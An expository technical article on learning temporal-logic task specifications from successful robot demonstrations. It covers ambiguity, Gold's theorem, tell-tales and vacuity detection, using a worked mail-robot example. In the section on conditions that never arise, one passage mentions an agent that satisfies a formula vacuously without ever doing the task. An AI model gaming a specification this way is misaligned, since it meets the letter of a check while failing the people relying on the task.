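# Ambiguity and identifiability when inferring temporal specifications from successful demonstrations

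## Demonstrations, traces and temporal formulas

Specification inference from demonstrations is the problem of working out an agent's task from records of the agent succeeding at it. The learner, usually a program, receives one or more successful runs and returns a formal statement of the task. A planner can then carry out the same task elsewhere, or a verifier can check other behaviour against the statement. Much of the research uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing the order and timing of events. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977, and computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs. The central difficulty is ambiguity, because any set of successful runs fits a great many formulas, most of which nobody intended.

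### Why learn a task by watching it

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to obtain a temporal specification. A person can state it, either as a formula or in an easier form that software translates into a formula. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good behaviour, and possibly of bad behaviour too.

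Writing a specification is harder than it looks. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers over two years and found errors in reading formulas, in judging traces and, most often, in translating English into LTL, which is what writing a specification requires. The project began at a research talk on robot planning, where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed.

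Language models now do much of this translation well. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0% on instructions to a robot that visits places and handles objects, 97.2% on commands to a mine rover, and 74.0% on sentences that call for nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of it on all three. Translation is probably better than demonstrations for a simple command that somebody can put into words. Demonstrations are useful when the words are missing or incomplete. For example, Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, consider users who could not write the formula but can recognise an acceptable run.

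Inverse reinforcement learning, an older way to learn from demonstrations, infers a reward function, a numerical score that the observed behaviour roughly maximises. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, repeat the complaints that people find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and that some goals are too complex in their timing for a reward function to represent. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, add that nobody has a principled way to combine the rewards for two subtasks, and that a learned reward can fail when the environment changes slightly. In their example, an agent on a grid must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. The reward learned from demonstrations produced a safe path on the original map. After the researchers removed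 one recharging tile, the same reward favoured a path through the lava, whereas the formula for "never touch lava" means the same thing on both maps.

### Traces and operators

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment. The running example is a mail robot with three propositions: m (the robot picks up mail), d (it delivers mail) and h (it enters a hazard zone). A trace lists the set of propositions that are true at each step. The trace ({m}, {}, {d}, {}) records a robot that picked up mail at step 1 and delivered mail at step 3, with no proposition true at steps 2 and 4. The trace omits everything else about the run, such as the route and the speed. Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible sets at each step, so there are 8⁴ = 4096 different four-step traces.

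Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, but demonstrations end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the finite version, LTLf. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and with temporal operators:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there.
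- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that point.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every remaining step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. So (¬d) U m describes runs in which the robot picks up mail at some step and makes no delivery before the first pickup. F(m ∧ F d) describes runs in which the robot picks up mail at some step and delivers at that step or a later one. Because "eventually" (F) includes the present, a single step {m, d} is enough to satisfy the second formula.

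Formulas can have unexpected meanings when a trace is finite. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no next step exists. The weak variant of *next*, which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) lists among the standard shorthands, is true at the last step. On an infinite trace, G F kitchen means that the robot keeps returning to the kitchen forever, and roboticists use it for patrols. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it only requires the robot to be in the kitchen at the last step.

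### Languages, specificity and size

The language of a formula is the set of all traces that satisfy it. Two formulas with the same language are equivalent, even if they look different. Formula A is more specific than formula B if A's language is a proper subset of B's, meaning that every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, and at least one trace satisfies B but not A. Many pairs of formulas are not equivalent, and neither formula is more specific than the other. For four-step traces, a computer can determine how two formulas are related by checking all 4096 traces. In general, De Giacomo and Vardi note that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on every input.

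LTLf cannot describe every set of traces. For example, no LTLf formula describes exactly the traces with an even number of steps, but a simple finite automaton (a machine that reads a trace step by step, then accepts or rejects it) can recognize them. This is one reason some researchers learn automata instead.

The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, give the example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has size six: the whole formula, p U G q, X(G q), G q, p and q. The repeated G q counts once. Other studies count differently. Roy and Huang, for example, count every node of the syntax tree but treat a negated proposition as a single node, so G(p → F ¬q) has size 5 by their count and 6 by the count of distinct subformulas. The same size limit can therefore allow different formulas in different studies.

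### The environment

The environment in which a demonstrator acts restricts what can happen, and is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. Kasenberg and Scheutz define this process with a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a starting state. They add a set of propositions and a labelling function, which assigns to each state the propositions true in it. They leave out the usual reward because the demonstrator's aim is what is to be learned.

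A run of the agent is a sequence of states and actions in which every transition has a probability above zero. The labelling function turns that sequence into a trace. A trace is reachable if some run produces it, and there may be far fewer reachable traces than the 4096 possible combinations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues start from the same model but define a specification without using a logic, as a set of state-and-action sequences of a fixed length. Formulas are then one convenient way to write such sets down.

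### Why the examples are all successes

In the standard learning problem, the learner receives positive examples, which satisfy the intended specification, and negative examples, which violate it. A formula is consistent if every positive example satisfies it and no negative example does. Neider and Roy survey about a dozen methods, nearly all of which need both kinds of example.

Negative examples are often missing outside the laboratory. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. The first is that recording a self-driving car or a medical device violating its specification might require hitting a pedestrian or injuring a patient. The second, probably more common, is that an observer who has only a black-box system can run it and record what it does, so every recording shows something the system can do.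 Human demonstrators add a similar bias, since a person who agrees to show a robot how to deliver mail will demonstrate successful deliveries.

Without negative examples, consistency is a weak test. The constant "true" passes because every trace satisfies it, and it is also the smallest possible formula.

### Two demonstrations and the formulas that fit them

Suppose a person wants the mail robot to pick up mail, deliver it, and stay out of the hazard zone throughout. In the notation above that is G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d). The learner does not know this. It has two demonstrations:

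- ({m}, {}, {d}, {})
- ({}, {m}, {}, {d})

All the descriptions in the following table are consistent with both.

| Formula | Meaning | Traces allowed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | anything at all | 4096 | 1 |
| F m | the robot picks up mail at some step | 3840 | 2 |
| F(m ∧ F d) | it picks up mail and delivers then or later | 3328 | 5 |
| G(m → XX d) | every pick-up has a delivery two steps later | 576 | 6 |
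| G ¬h | it never enters the hazard zone | 256 | 3 |
| G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) | it delivers the mail and avoids the hazard zone | 208 | 9 |
| exactly these two traces | it does what it did in one of the demonstrations | 2 | 24 |

A trace fails F m if m is absent at all four steps. This leaves four possible sets per step, so 4⁴ = 256 traces fail and 4096 − 256 = 3840 satisfy the formula. Similarly, 256 traces satisfy G ¬h, since h must be absent at all four steps.

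To count the four-step traces that satisfy F(m ∧ F d), we can first ignore h and consider the 4⁴ = 256 patterns of m and d. A pattern fails if m never occurs, which happens in 2⁴ = 16 patterns. It also fails if m occurs but no delivery comes at or after the first pick-up. For a given first pick-up step, d is free at the earlier steps, m is free at the later steps, and all other values are determined. This leaves three yes-or-no choices, so 2³ = 8 patterns fail for each of the four possible steps, or 32 in total. The formula therefore fails on 48 patterns and holds on 208. If h can be true or false at each step, there are 208 × 16 = 3328 satisfying traces. If h must stay false, there are 208.

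Unlike the other formulas, G(m → XX d) requires a two-step delay, which nobody asked for. The addressee's desk may just have happened to be two steps from the mail room on both occasions. Because X is false at the last step, the formula forbids any pick-up at steps 3 and 4. A pick-up at step 1 requires a delivery at step 3, and a pick-up at step 2 requires one at step 4. Each pair has three permitted combinations, d is free at steps 1 and 2, and h is free throughout, so the count is 3 × 3 × 4 × 16 = 576. With the weak variant of *next*, it would be 2304.

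The size of 24 in the last row comes from writing out all three propositions at every step of both traces. Another encoding may be shorter.

A formula can allow fewer traces than another without being more specific. G ¬h allows far fewer traces than F m, but a robot that stands idle for four steps satisfies G ¬h and violates F m, so neither language contains the other. The intended formula is more specific than both, and the pair of demonstrations is more specific than everything else in the table.

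The seven rows are a tiny sample. There are 4096 possible four-step traces, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sets of them, and 2⁴⁰⁹⁴ of those sets contain both demonstrations. Each of these sets has a formula, since a long enough disjunction can list its traces one by one. A third distinct demonstration would halve the number of candidates to 2⁴⁰⁹³.

Even this assumes that the recordings are accurate. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, instead let the true trace differ from the observed one in a limited number of entries. Each demonstration of the mail robot has twelve entries, three propositions at four steps, so if the sensors misread at most one entry, the true trace could be any of 13. The rest of the argument assumes the recordings are correct, because the ambiguity is severe even without sensor errors.

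The ambiguity has three sources. First, some consistent formulas are too general. F(m ∧ F d) admits 3120 traces that the person would reject, all of which visit the hazard zone. Second, others are too narrow. A learner that added the two-step delay to the intended formula would accept only 20 of the 208 traces that the intended formula allows, and would reject a robot that delivered the mail promptly. Third, two formulas may be indistinguishable in the given environment. If a locked door keeps the robot out of every hazard zone, F(m ∧ F d) and G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) allow the same reachable traces, and Roy and Huang observe that even a learner free to choose its own feasible test runs cannot tell such formulas apart.

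## Why successful examples cannot rule out a formula that is too general

A successful demonstration can refute a formula that is too narrow, but never one that is too general. Suppose formula A is more specific than formula B, so every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. If a person has A in mind, every demonstration satisfies both formulas, and no number of demonstrations can rule out B. If the person instead has B in mind and the learner has guessed A, a demonstration may satisfy B but violate A, which would refute the guess.

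For the mail robot, let A be the intended formula, G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), and let B be F(m ∧ F d), which omits the requirement to avoid the hazard zone. Every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, so B still fits even if the person demonstrates all 208 four-step traces that satisfy A. The formula "true" is more general than every formula not equivalent to it, so in a class that includes "true", successes alone can never eliminate all the rivals of any other formula.

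Linguists face the same problem in explaining how children learn language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, imagines a child who is learning English but adopts a larger language that also allows "Kicked Mary the boy". Every English sentence she hears also fits the larger language, so she has no reason to give it up unless somebody corrects her. Children do learn English, however. A learner can prefer some consistent formulas to others and guess correctly even when the examples have not ruled out the rest, though whether any rule for guessing always works is a separate question.

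### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold answered that question for formal languages in 1967. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe his model in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples from a target language. The examples can come in any order and can repeat, but every member of the language must eventually appear. After each example, the learner names a language. It identifies the target in the limit if it eventually names the target and never changes its answer again. It need not know when it has done so. To identify a class of languages, one learner must succeed on every language in the class and on every permitted sequence.

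Some infinite classes are easy to identify, such as the class of all finite languages. The learner can guess the set of examples it has seen, and once every member of the language has appeared, the guess stays correct. Gold proved that adding a single infinite language makes the class impossible to identify. The proof constructs, for any learner, a sequence on which that learner fails. Let the infinite language be L, with members w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on.

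1. Show w₁ over and over. This is a permitted sequence for the finite language {w₁}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {w₁}.
2. When it does, show w₂, and then keep repeating w₁ and w₂. The sequence is now a permitted one for {w₁, w₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {w₁, w₂}.
3. Add w₃, and continue in this way, with one new member each time the learner catches up.

If the learner never guesses the finite language for some stage, the sequence keeps presenting examples from that language forever, and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner guesses correctly at every stage, every member of L eventually appears, so the sequence is a permitted one for L. But the learner never settles on L, because it guesses a new finite language at each stage.

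The argument does not depend on how the learner works. Johnson stresses this because several psychologists and philosophers had thought the theorem applied only to unbiased learners, or to learners with unlimited memory. The theorem also covers a learner that switches from one language to another after 1,000 sentences in a row, none of which belongs only to the first language. A robot that concluded after 1,000 safe demonstrations that hazards were forbidden would be using such a rule. The rule might be sensible, but no rule works for every language in Gold's class.

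### Why the theorem covers LTLf

Recall that a long enough disjunction in LTLf can list the traces of any finite set. Each part of the disjunction describes one trace, by stating which propositions are true and false at each step and then stating that the trace ends. Take the first demonstration, ({m}, {}, {d}, {}). Write M for m ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h, D for d ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬h, and N for ¬m ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h. The formula is

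M ∧ X(N ∧ X(D ∧ X(N ∧ ¬X true)))

The subformula ¬X true holds only at the last step, so it marks the end of the trace. Because traces may have any length, the formula "true" defines an infinite language, which can serve as the one in Gold's theorem. As Roy and colleagues note, Gold's result therefore rules out exact identification from positive examples for both LTLf and finite automata.

The same problem arises with formulas people would actually write, not just with lists of traces. For example, a task might have the deadline "the robot picks up mail at step 1", "within two steps" (m ∨ X m), "within three steps" (m ∨ X m ∨ XX m), and so on. Each deadline is stricter than the next, and a trace satisfies F m exactly when it meets one of them. Johnson's version of the proof needs only an infinite chain of growing languages and their union. The demonstrator shows runs that meet the one-step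 deadline until the learner guesses it, then runs that meet the two-step deadline, and so on. So no learner can identify both "eventually" and every possible deadline from successes alone.

Negative examples would remove the obstacle, since a late pick-up marked as a failure refutes F m. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that a learner can identify every member of a countable class, such as LTLf, if it eventually sees every possible example labelled as positive or negative. The learner lists the class and always names the first entry that fits the examples so far. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a result by Peng and colleagues in which the extra information is instead the computation by which a machine accepts each example. This lets a learner identify regular languages and the richer classes above them in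 the Chomsky hierarchy, but a person steering a robot through a delivery provides nothing comparable.

### Tell-tales

Without extra information, the remaining option is to restrict the class. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify from positive examples, using a condition based on what she called a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L in a given class is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L.

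Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risking a permanent mistake. The target contains T, so it cannot be a proper subset of L. If the guess is wrong, the target therefore has a member outside L, and the learner will eventually see that member and can reject L.

Tell-tales are also necessary. Suppose a learner has settled on L after finitely many examples and will keep L as long as it sees only members of L. If a smaller language in the class contained all those examples, the learner would stay with L even when the smaller language was the target. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that the existence of tell-tales is not enough, because the learner must also be able to generate them. According to Lange and colleagues, a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale one by one is sufficient, even if it never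 signals that the list is complete.

The deadline "within five steps" has a tell-tale consisting of one trace, in which the first pick-up comes at step 5, because that trace violates every shorter deadline. F m has no tell-tale. For any finite set of traces that satisfy F m, let n be the step of the latest first pick-up. All the traces then meet the n-step deadline, which is more specific than F m. If we remove F m from the class, a learner can identify every deadline by guessing the shortest one that fits the traces. If we instead keep F m but allow no deadline longer than 100 steps, a trace with its first pick-up at step 101 becomes a tell-tale for F m.

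Letting the learner give several answers at once does not make full LTLf identifiable. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) let the learner make k guesses at each step and require that, from some point on, at least one of them is always right. They prove that a class can be learned this way exactly when it splits into k parts that are each identifiable with a single guess. Two guesses are enough for the finite languages plus "true", because one guess can always be "true" and the other can be the set of examples so far.

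LTLf as a whole cannot be split into k identifiable parts for any finite k. Suppose it could. The formula "true" belongs to one part and has a tell-tale there. Forbidding one trace outside that tell-tale gives a formula that is more specific than "true" but still allows the whole tell-tale, so it must belong to a different part, where it has its own tell-tale. Forbidding another trace, outside both tell-tales, gives a formula that cannot belong to either part for the same reason. After k rounds, the resulting formula belongs to none of the k parts, which contradicts the assumption.

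### Guessing small

Tell-tales suggest that the learner should guess the smallest language that fits the examples and widen that guess only when an example falls outside it. Lange and colleagues trace this policy, called the subset principle, to work on language acquisition by Berwick (1985) and Wexler. It relies on further successes to correct a guess that is too narrow.

A learner cannot always follow the policy of choosing the smallest language that fits the demonstrations. Lange and colleagues report a class of languages that is identifiable in the limit, but not by any learner that keeps its guess until an example contradicts it. To identify such a class, the learner must sometimes guess too generally and later withdraw the guess without having seen a counterexample. In full LTLf, the smallest language that fits is always the set of demonstrations itself, so a learner that follows the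 policy only memorises them. Roy and colleagues avoid this by limiting the size of the formula.

With a fixed set of propositions, a size limit also makes the class finite, and the subset principle always succeeds eventually in a finite class. To prove this, let H be a finite class that contains the intended formula φ, counting equivalent formulas as one. For each formula ψ in H whose language does not include all of φ's language, choose a trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ. The set S of chosen traces is finite because it contains at most one trace for each formula in H other than φ.

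Every trace in S satisfies φ, so if the demonstrations eventually cover φ's language, all of S appears after finitely many of them. Together, the traces in S refute every formula whose language does not include φ's, and no demonstration ever refutes φ. This makes φ the most specific formula still consistent with the examples, so a learner that follows the subset principle names φ from then on.

Lange and colleagues call a set like S a characteristic set, another idea of Angluin's. It also eliminates formulas that are neither more specific nor more general than the target, which a tell-tale need not do.

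For the mail robot, suppose the class consists of the first six formulas in the earlier table, plus a seventh that combines the intended formula with the two-step delay. All seven fit the two original demonstrations. The seventh is the most specific, so the learner guesses it, and this guess is too strict. The person then demonstrates ({m}, {d}, {}, {}), a delivery one step after pick-up, which refutes both formulas that require the delay. The intended formula is now the most specific of the five that remain, and no further successful demonstration can change that. F(m ∧ F d) and "true" will also fit every successful demonstration, but the learner does not choose them because they are less specific.

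If the seventh formula were missing, the learner would face a tie after the first two demonstrations, because neither the delay formula G(m → XX d) nor the intended formula is more specific than the other. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, describe a learner that handles ties by answering with the intersection of all consistent languages, even if that intersection is outside the class. Here the intersection is the language of the missing seventh formula. If the target is in the class, the intersection contains only acceptable traces, so the learner can err only by rejecting good traces, and further successes can correct that error.

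### When the assumptions fail

The proof for finite classes assumes that the class contains the intended formula and that the demonstrations eventually cover the formula's whole language. Roy and Huang state the first assumption explicitly. They search LTLf formulas up to a given size and nesting depth of temporal operators, and they promise exact identification only if the target is among them.

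A learner given only successful examples cannot detect that its size limit is too low, because the formula "true" fits every example and so there is always at least one consistent formula. The learner could keep raising the limit as a precaution, but without a final limit the class becomes all of LTLf, and Gold's theorem applies again.

The assumption about coverage is probably the less realistic of the two, because people demonstrate what they would like a robot to do and seldom everything they would tolerate. Demonstrations have to be more varied when a person requires less. Suppose the person in the mail example has no requirements, so the right answer is "true". To reach it within the class of seven formulas, the learner must see a run with no pick-up, which rules out F m, and a run in which no delivery comes two steps after a pick-up, which rules out G(m → XX d). At least one run must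 also enter the hazard zone. Few people would think of demonstrating any of this.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, study what a learner can achieve when the examples cover only an infinite part of the target language. In one of their examples, each candidate language contains every natural number except one. If the missing number is odd and the learner sees only even numbers, it can never work out which number is missing. Kleinberg and Wei therefore ask the learner only to settle on a language that contains everything in the part shown and nothing outside the target, and they characterise the classes for which this is possible. By this standard, a mail robot that only ever saw two-step deliveries would be right to insist on the delay forever, which would be safe but presumably inconvenient for its owner.

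### No fixed number of demonstrations is enough

Even when both assumptions hold, the learner is guaranteed only to find the correct formula eventually. In the mail example, one more demonstration corrected the learner, but the person might have taken any amount of time to provide it.

Yang and colleagues ask when some fixed number of different positive examples is enough to identify any target in a class, whatever order the examples arrive in. They assume that each target has infinitely many positive examples. Under that assumption, such a number exists exactly when there is a limit d on how many positive examples two different targets can share. Any d + 1 different examples are then enough, because at most one target can contain them all. If there is no limit, then for any number N, some two targets share at least N examples. A demonstrator can show N of the shared examples first, and the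 learner's answer will then be wrong for at least one of the two targets.

Having infinitely many candidates does not by itself prevent examples from identifying the right one. For example, Yang and colleagues consider the class of straight lines y = ax + b on a grid of natural numbers. The class is infinite, but two different lines meet in at most one point, so two distinct points identify a line.

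Temporal formulas usually overlap far more than lines do. If A is more specific than B, every run that satisfies A also satisfies B, and most useful specifications have infinitely many satisfying runs because runs can have any length. Formulas also tend to overlap when neither is more specific than the other. For example, infinitely many runs satisfy both F m and G ¬h. A class of formulas can meet the condition only if its members almost exclude one another, as F m and G ¬m do.

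Even a class of two formulas can fail the condition, for example the intended formula with and without the two-step delay. If all runs had four steps, any 21 different successes would include one without the delay, because only 20 traces satisfy the stricter formula. With no limit on length, a million different successes could all have the delay, and a learner that follows the subset principle would still require the delay.

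## Formulas that hold trivially

A learner that looks for the smallest formula consistent with successful demonstrations can always answer "true". Roy and colleagues point out that learners of automata have the same problem, since a single-state automaton can accept every trace. Small size is a sensible criterion when the learner also has negative examples, because one negative example rules out "true" and everything equivalent to it.

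### Banning the constant

Removing "true" from the hypothesis class is not enough, because many other formulas have the same language. The formula h → h has size 2, and h ∨ ¬h has size 3. F h ∨ G ¬h, which has size 5, mentions the hazard zone but means only that the robot enters it at some step or never does. Some of these formulas are trivially true only because traces end. For example, F ¬X true means that the trace has a last step. Every finite trace satisfies it and no infinite trace does, so a list of banned formulas from a textbook on ordinary LTL would not include it.

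A better approach is to test each candidate. A formula is trivially true exactly when no trace satisfies its negation, and software can check this. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates English requirements into LTL, runs such a check with the Spot software library. It treats a formula satisfied by every trace or by none as a likely sign of a failed translation. Neider and Roy describe a quicker filter by Ghiorzi and colleagues, who discard such formulas by checking candidates against positive and negative examples in turn. A learner without negative examples cannot use this filter.

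A formula that is not trivially true can still contain a tautology. For example, F m ∧ (h ∨ ¬h) is equivalent to F m, so the second conjunct is redundant. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* considers how to find such redundant parts without a system to check the formula against.

Even a perfect test for tautologies would not help the learner much. With tautologies excluded, the smallest formulas that fit the two mail-robot demonstrations have size 2. They are X true, which only requires a second step, and F m, F d, ¬d and ¬h, none of which is close to the task. For example, ¬h without a G in front only keeps the robot out of the hazard zone at the first step.

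### Conditions that never arise

The formula G(request → F reply) requires a reply, immediately or later, to every request. A trace without any requests satisfies it vacuously. The formula still rules out traces with an unanswered request, so it is not a tautology. But an agent trained to satisfy it could succeed without ever replying. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) proposes an audit for this kind of success in reinforcement learning.

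For the mail robot, consider G(h → F d), which means that whenever the robot enters the hazard zone, it delivers mail then or later. Both demonstrations satisfy this formula because h never occurs in them, although nobody asked for it. To count the traces it allows, let k be the step of the last delivery. The robot may be in the hazard zone only at step k or earlier, so h is free at k steps and d is free at the k − 1 steps before the last delivery. This gives 2²ᵏ⁻¹ patterns of h and d, which is 2, 8, 32 or 128 for k from 1 to 4. If there are no deliveries, h can never hold, which adds one pattern for a total of 171. Since m is free at all four steps, the formula allows 171 × 16 = 2736 traces and forbids 1360.

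The demonstrations fit G(h → G ¬d) equally well. Under this rule, a robot that has entered the hazard zone must never deliver mail again. The two rules require opposite behavior after a robot enters the zone. No robot could then obey both, so together they are equivalent to G ¬h.

Of the 4096 traces, 256 avoid the hazard zone. A formula that allows all 256 can allow or forbid each of the other 3840 independently, so 2³⁸⁴⁰ non-equivalent formulas restrict only traces that enter the zone. No demonstration that stays out of the zone can refute any of these formulas.

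Conditional formulas also occur in practice. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) learned formulas from 10,000 drone traces, all positive examples. One was (F x₃) → (G x₃), which they read as "either the UAV always glides, or it never glides". A flight without any gliding satisfies it vacuously. The formula is still strict, since only two of the 16 possible patterns of gliding over four steps satisfy it. A formula is therefore not permissive just because many traces satisfy it vacuously.

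### Vacuity detection in model checking

Hardware engineers dealt with this problem long before people tried to learn formulas from demonstrations. They use model checkers, programs that decide whether every behaviour of a modelled system satisfies a formula. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of formulas held vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and gave a procedure for detecting them. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later generalised the procedure. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely include such a check, but nothing equivalent exists for the tests that developers use to decide whether an AI agent has finished a job.

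Ben-David and Kupferman describe the usual method of checking for vacuity in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. Given a formula that holds, the checker replaces each subformula in turn with a constant that makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. The constant is "false" if the subformula lies under an even number of negations and "true" if it lies under an odd number. The left side of an implication counts as lying under a negation, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b. If the harder formula also holds, the subformula made no difference, and the original formula holds vacuously. The method adds a moderate amount of computation. *LASA* (2025), which applies it to security properties that language models write for chips, cites a bound of roughly one model-checking run per subformula.

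A learner can run the same test on its demonstrations instead of on the system. For G(h → F d), substituting "false" for d gives G(h → F false), which is equivalent to G ¬h. Both demonstrations satisfy this, so G(h → F d) holds vacuously. Substituting "true" for h gives G F d, which on a finite trace requires a delivery at the last step. The first demonstration fails this, but a formula holds vacuously if even one of its subformulas doesn't affect whether it holds.

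The test also gives the learner a better candidate, because the harder formula fits the same demonstrations and is at least as specific as the original. Here it is G ¬h, which is part of what the person wanted.

In practice, the test raises many alarms that users do not care about. Ben-David and Kupferman give the example of a traffic light with the specification G(car → F green). Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light also satisfies G F green, so the checker reports a vacuous pass although nothing is wrong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, also notes that engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. When false alarms are common, designers may ignore all the reports. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank alarms by how improbable the harder formula would be under random behaviour, which puts "no car ever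 comes" above "the light keeps turning green".

Vacuous passes can also be rare. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which verifies programs for industrial controllers, found only 2 among 207 properties. Those properties came from an existing benchmark suite, so the result is weak evidence of how often vacuity occurs in new designs, and even weaker evidence of how often it occurs when a program generates thousands of formulas.

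Another weakness is that the test can give equivalent formulas different verdicts. On the two demonstrations, G ¬h passes because substituting "true" for h gives a formula that no trace satisfies. The equivalent formula G(h → F d) ∧ G(h → G ¬d) fails because substituting "false" for the first d gives a formula that both demonstrations satisfy.

A condition that never arises in a sample may still arise in the system. A model checker can establish that no request ever occurs because it examines every behaviour of the model. If two demonstrations contain no hazard, the robot may be unable to reach one, or the person may have led it down a different corridor. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that learns a model from recorded traces and checks whether a requirement's condition ever arises. Merging states to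 generalise the model can change the answer, so the tool also checks an earlier version that contains only the observed behaviour.

### Support and confidence

Specification miners, which search program logs for rules, use counts instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (Lemieux and Beschastnikh) describes a tool that takes a template such as "x is always followed by y" and substitutes every pair of logged events for x and y. It can compute three statistics for each resulting rule. The support potential is the number of time points at which the log could have falsified the rule, the support is the number of those points at which it did not, and the confidence is the support divided by the support potential.

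The two mail-robot demonstrations have eight steps in total, with two pick-ups, two deliveries and no hazards.

| Rule | Support potential | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(m → F d): a delivery follows every pick-up | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| G(m → XX d): the delivery comes exactly two steps later | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| G(d → F m): a pick-up follows every delivery | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G(h → F d): a delivery follows every hazard | 0 | 0 | undefined |
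| G ¬h: the robot never enters the hazard zone | 8 | 8 | 1 |

By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 but no minimum support, so it reports rules that were never tested in the log. Raising the minimum support to 1, which Texada offers as an option, would remove G(h → F d) but not the accidental two-step delay, because that rule has the same figures as the sensible rule above it.

Lower confidence thresholds are useful for imperfect logs. If the robot makes 100 pick-ups and three are never followed by a delivery, G(m → F d) is false, but its confidence is still 0.97. Lemieux and Beschastnikh also use the counts to explore how programs behave. In their log of a stack, a data structure that stores and returns objects, 654 of 8212 events added an object and 402 removed one, so they infer that several objects probably stayed on the stack.

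They concede that the statistics suit "x is always followed by y" best and are only approximations for other templates. For example, in the last row of the table, all eight steps could have falsified G ¬h, but if the same prohibition were written as the conditional rule G(h → false), a miner that counts occurrences of the condition would give it a support potential of zero.

Researchers in declarative process mining, who extract rules from records of how organisations work, have tried to remove this dependence on wording. In *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining*, Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016) present a method that records, after each event in a trace, whether the trace so far satisfies or violates the rule, whether any continuation could change that, and which events could come next without breaking the rule for good. An event is relevant if it changes any of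 these, and a trace satisfies a rule vacuously if it satisfies the rule but contains no relevant event. In the paper's example, a glucose measurement must follow every meal, and a meal is relevant because it creates an obligation to measure. Equivalent formulas always receive the same verdict, because the method depends only on which traces satisfy the formula.

Maggi and colleagues tested the method on a real event log. With four standard templates, 21 rules held throughout the log, but only 6 of them held non-vacuously. A longer template, which requires that if three tasks occur in a given order, two more follow in order, produced 1272 rules that held vacuously throughout the log. Longer conditions are met less often, and more placeholders give the miner more combinations to try, so a richer hypothesis class should produce more vacuous rules.

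### Rules that the demonstrator never came close to breaking

All of these filters rely on the assumption that an untested rule is probably unimportant, which is often wrong for safety rules. Suppose the mail robot's owner would tolerate a brief entry into the hazard zone as long as the robot leaves at the next step (G(h → X ¬h)). A careful demonstrator never enters the zone, so this rule has a support of zero, just like the useless rule G(h → F d). A filter that removes G(h → F d) for lack of support therefore removes the safety rule too. If the learner keeps both, it has no reason to reject the rest of the 2³⁸⁴⁰ rules.

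A higher support threshold makes this worse. For example, if three of 10,000 recorded car journeys include emergency braking for a pedestrian, a threshold of ten would discard the rule about braking but keep many rules about indicators and lane changes. Better drivers would worsen the problem because they would need to brake hard even less often.

Under the definition that Maggi and colleagues propose, a miner that insists on non-vacuous rules would discard a flat prohibition such as G ¬h ("never enter the hazard zone"), however many demonstrations it was given. Here each step of the robot's trace counts as one event. At the start, the rule holds and the only forbidden events are those that include h. A step outside the hazard zone changes neither fact, so it is not relevant. The only relevant event is a violation, so every trace that obeys the prohibition satisfies it vacuously.

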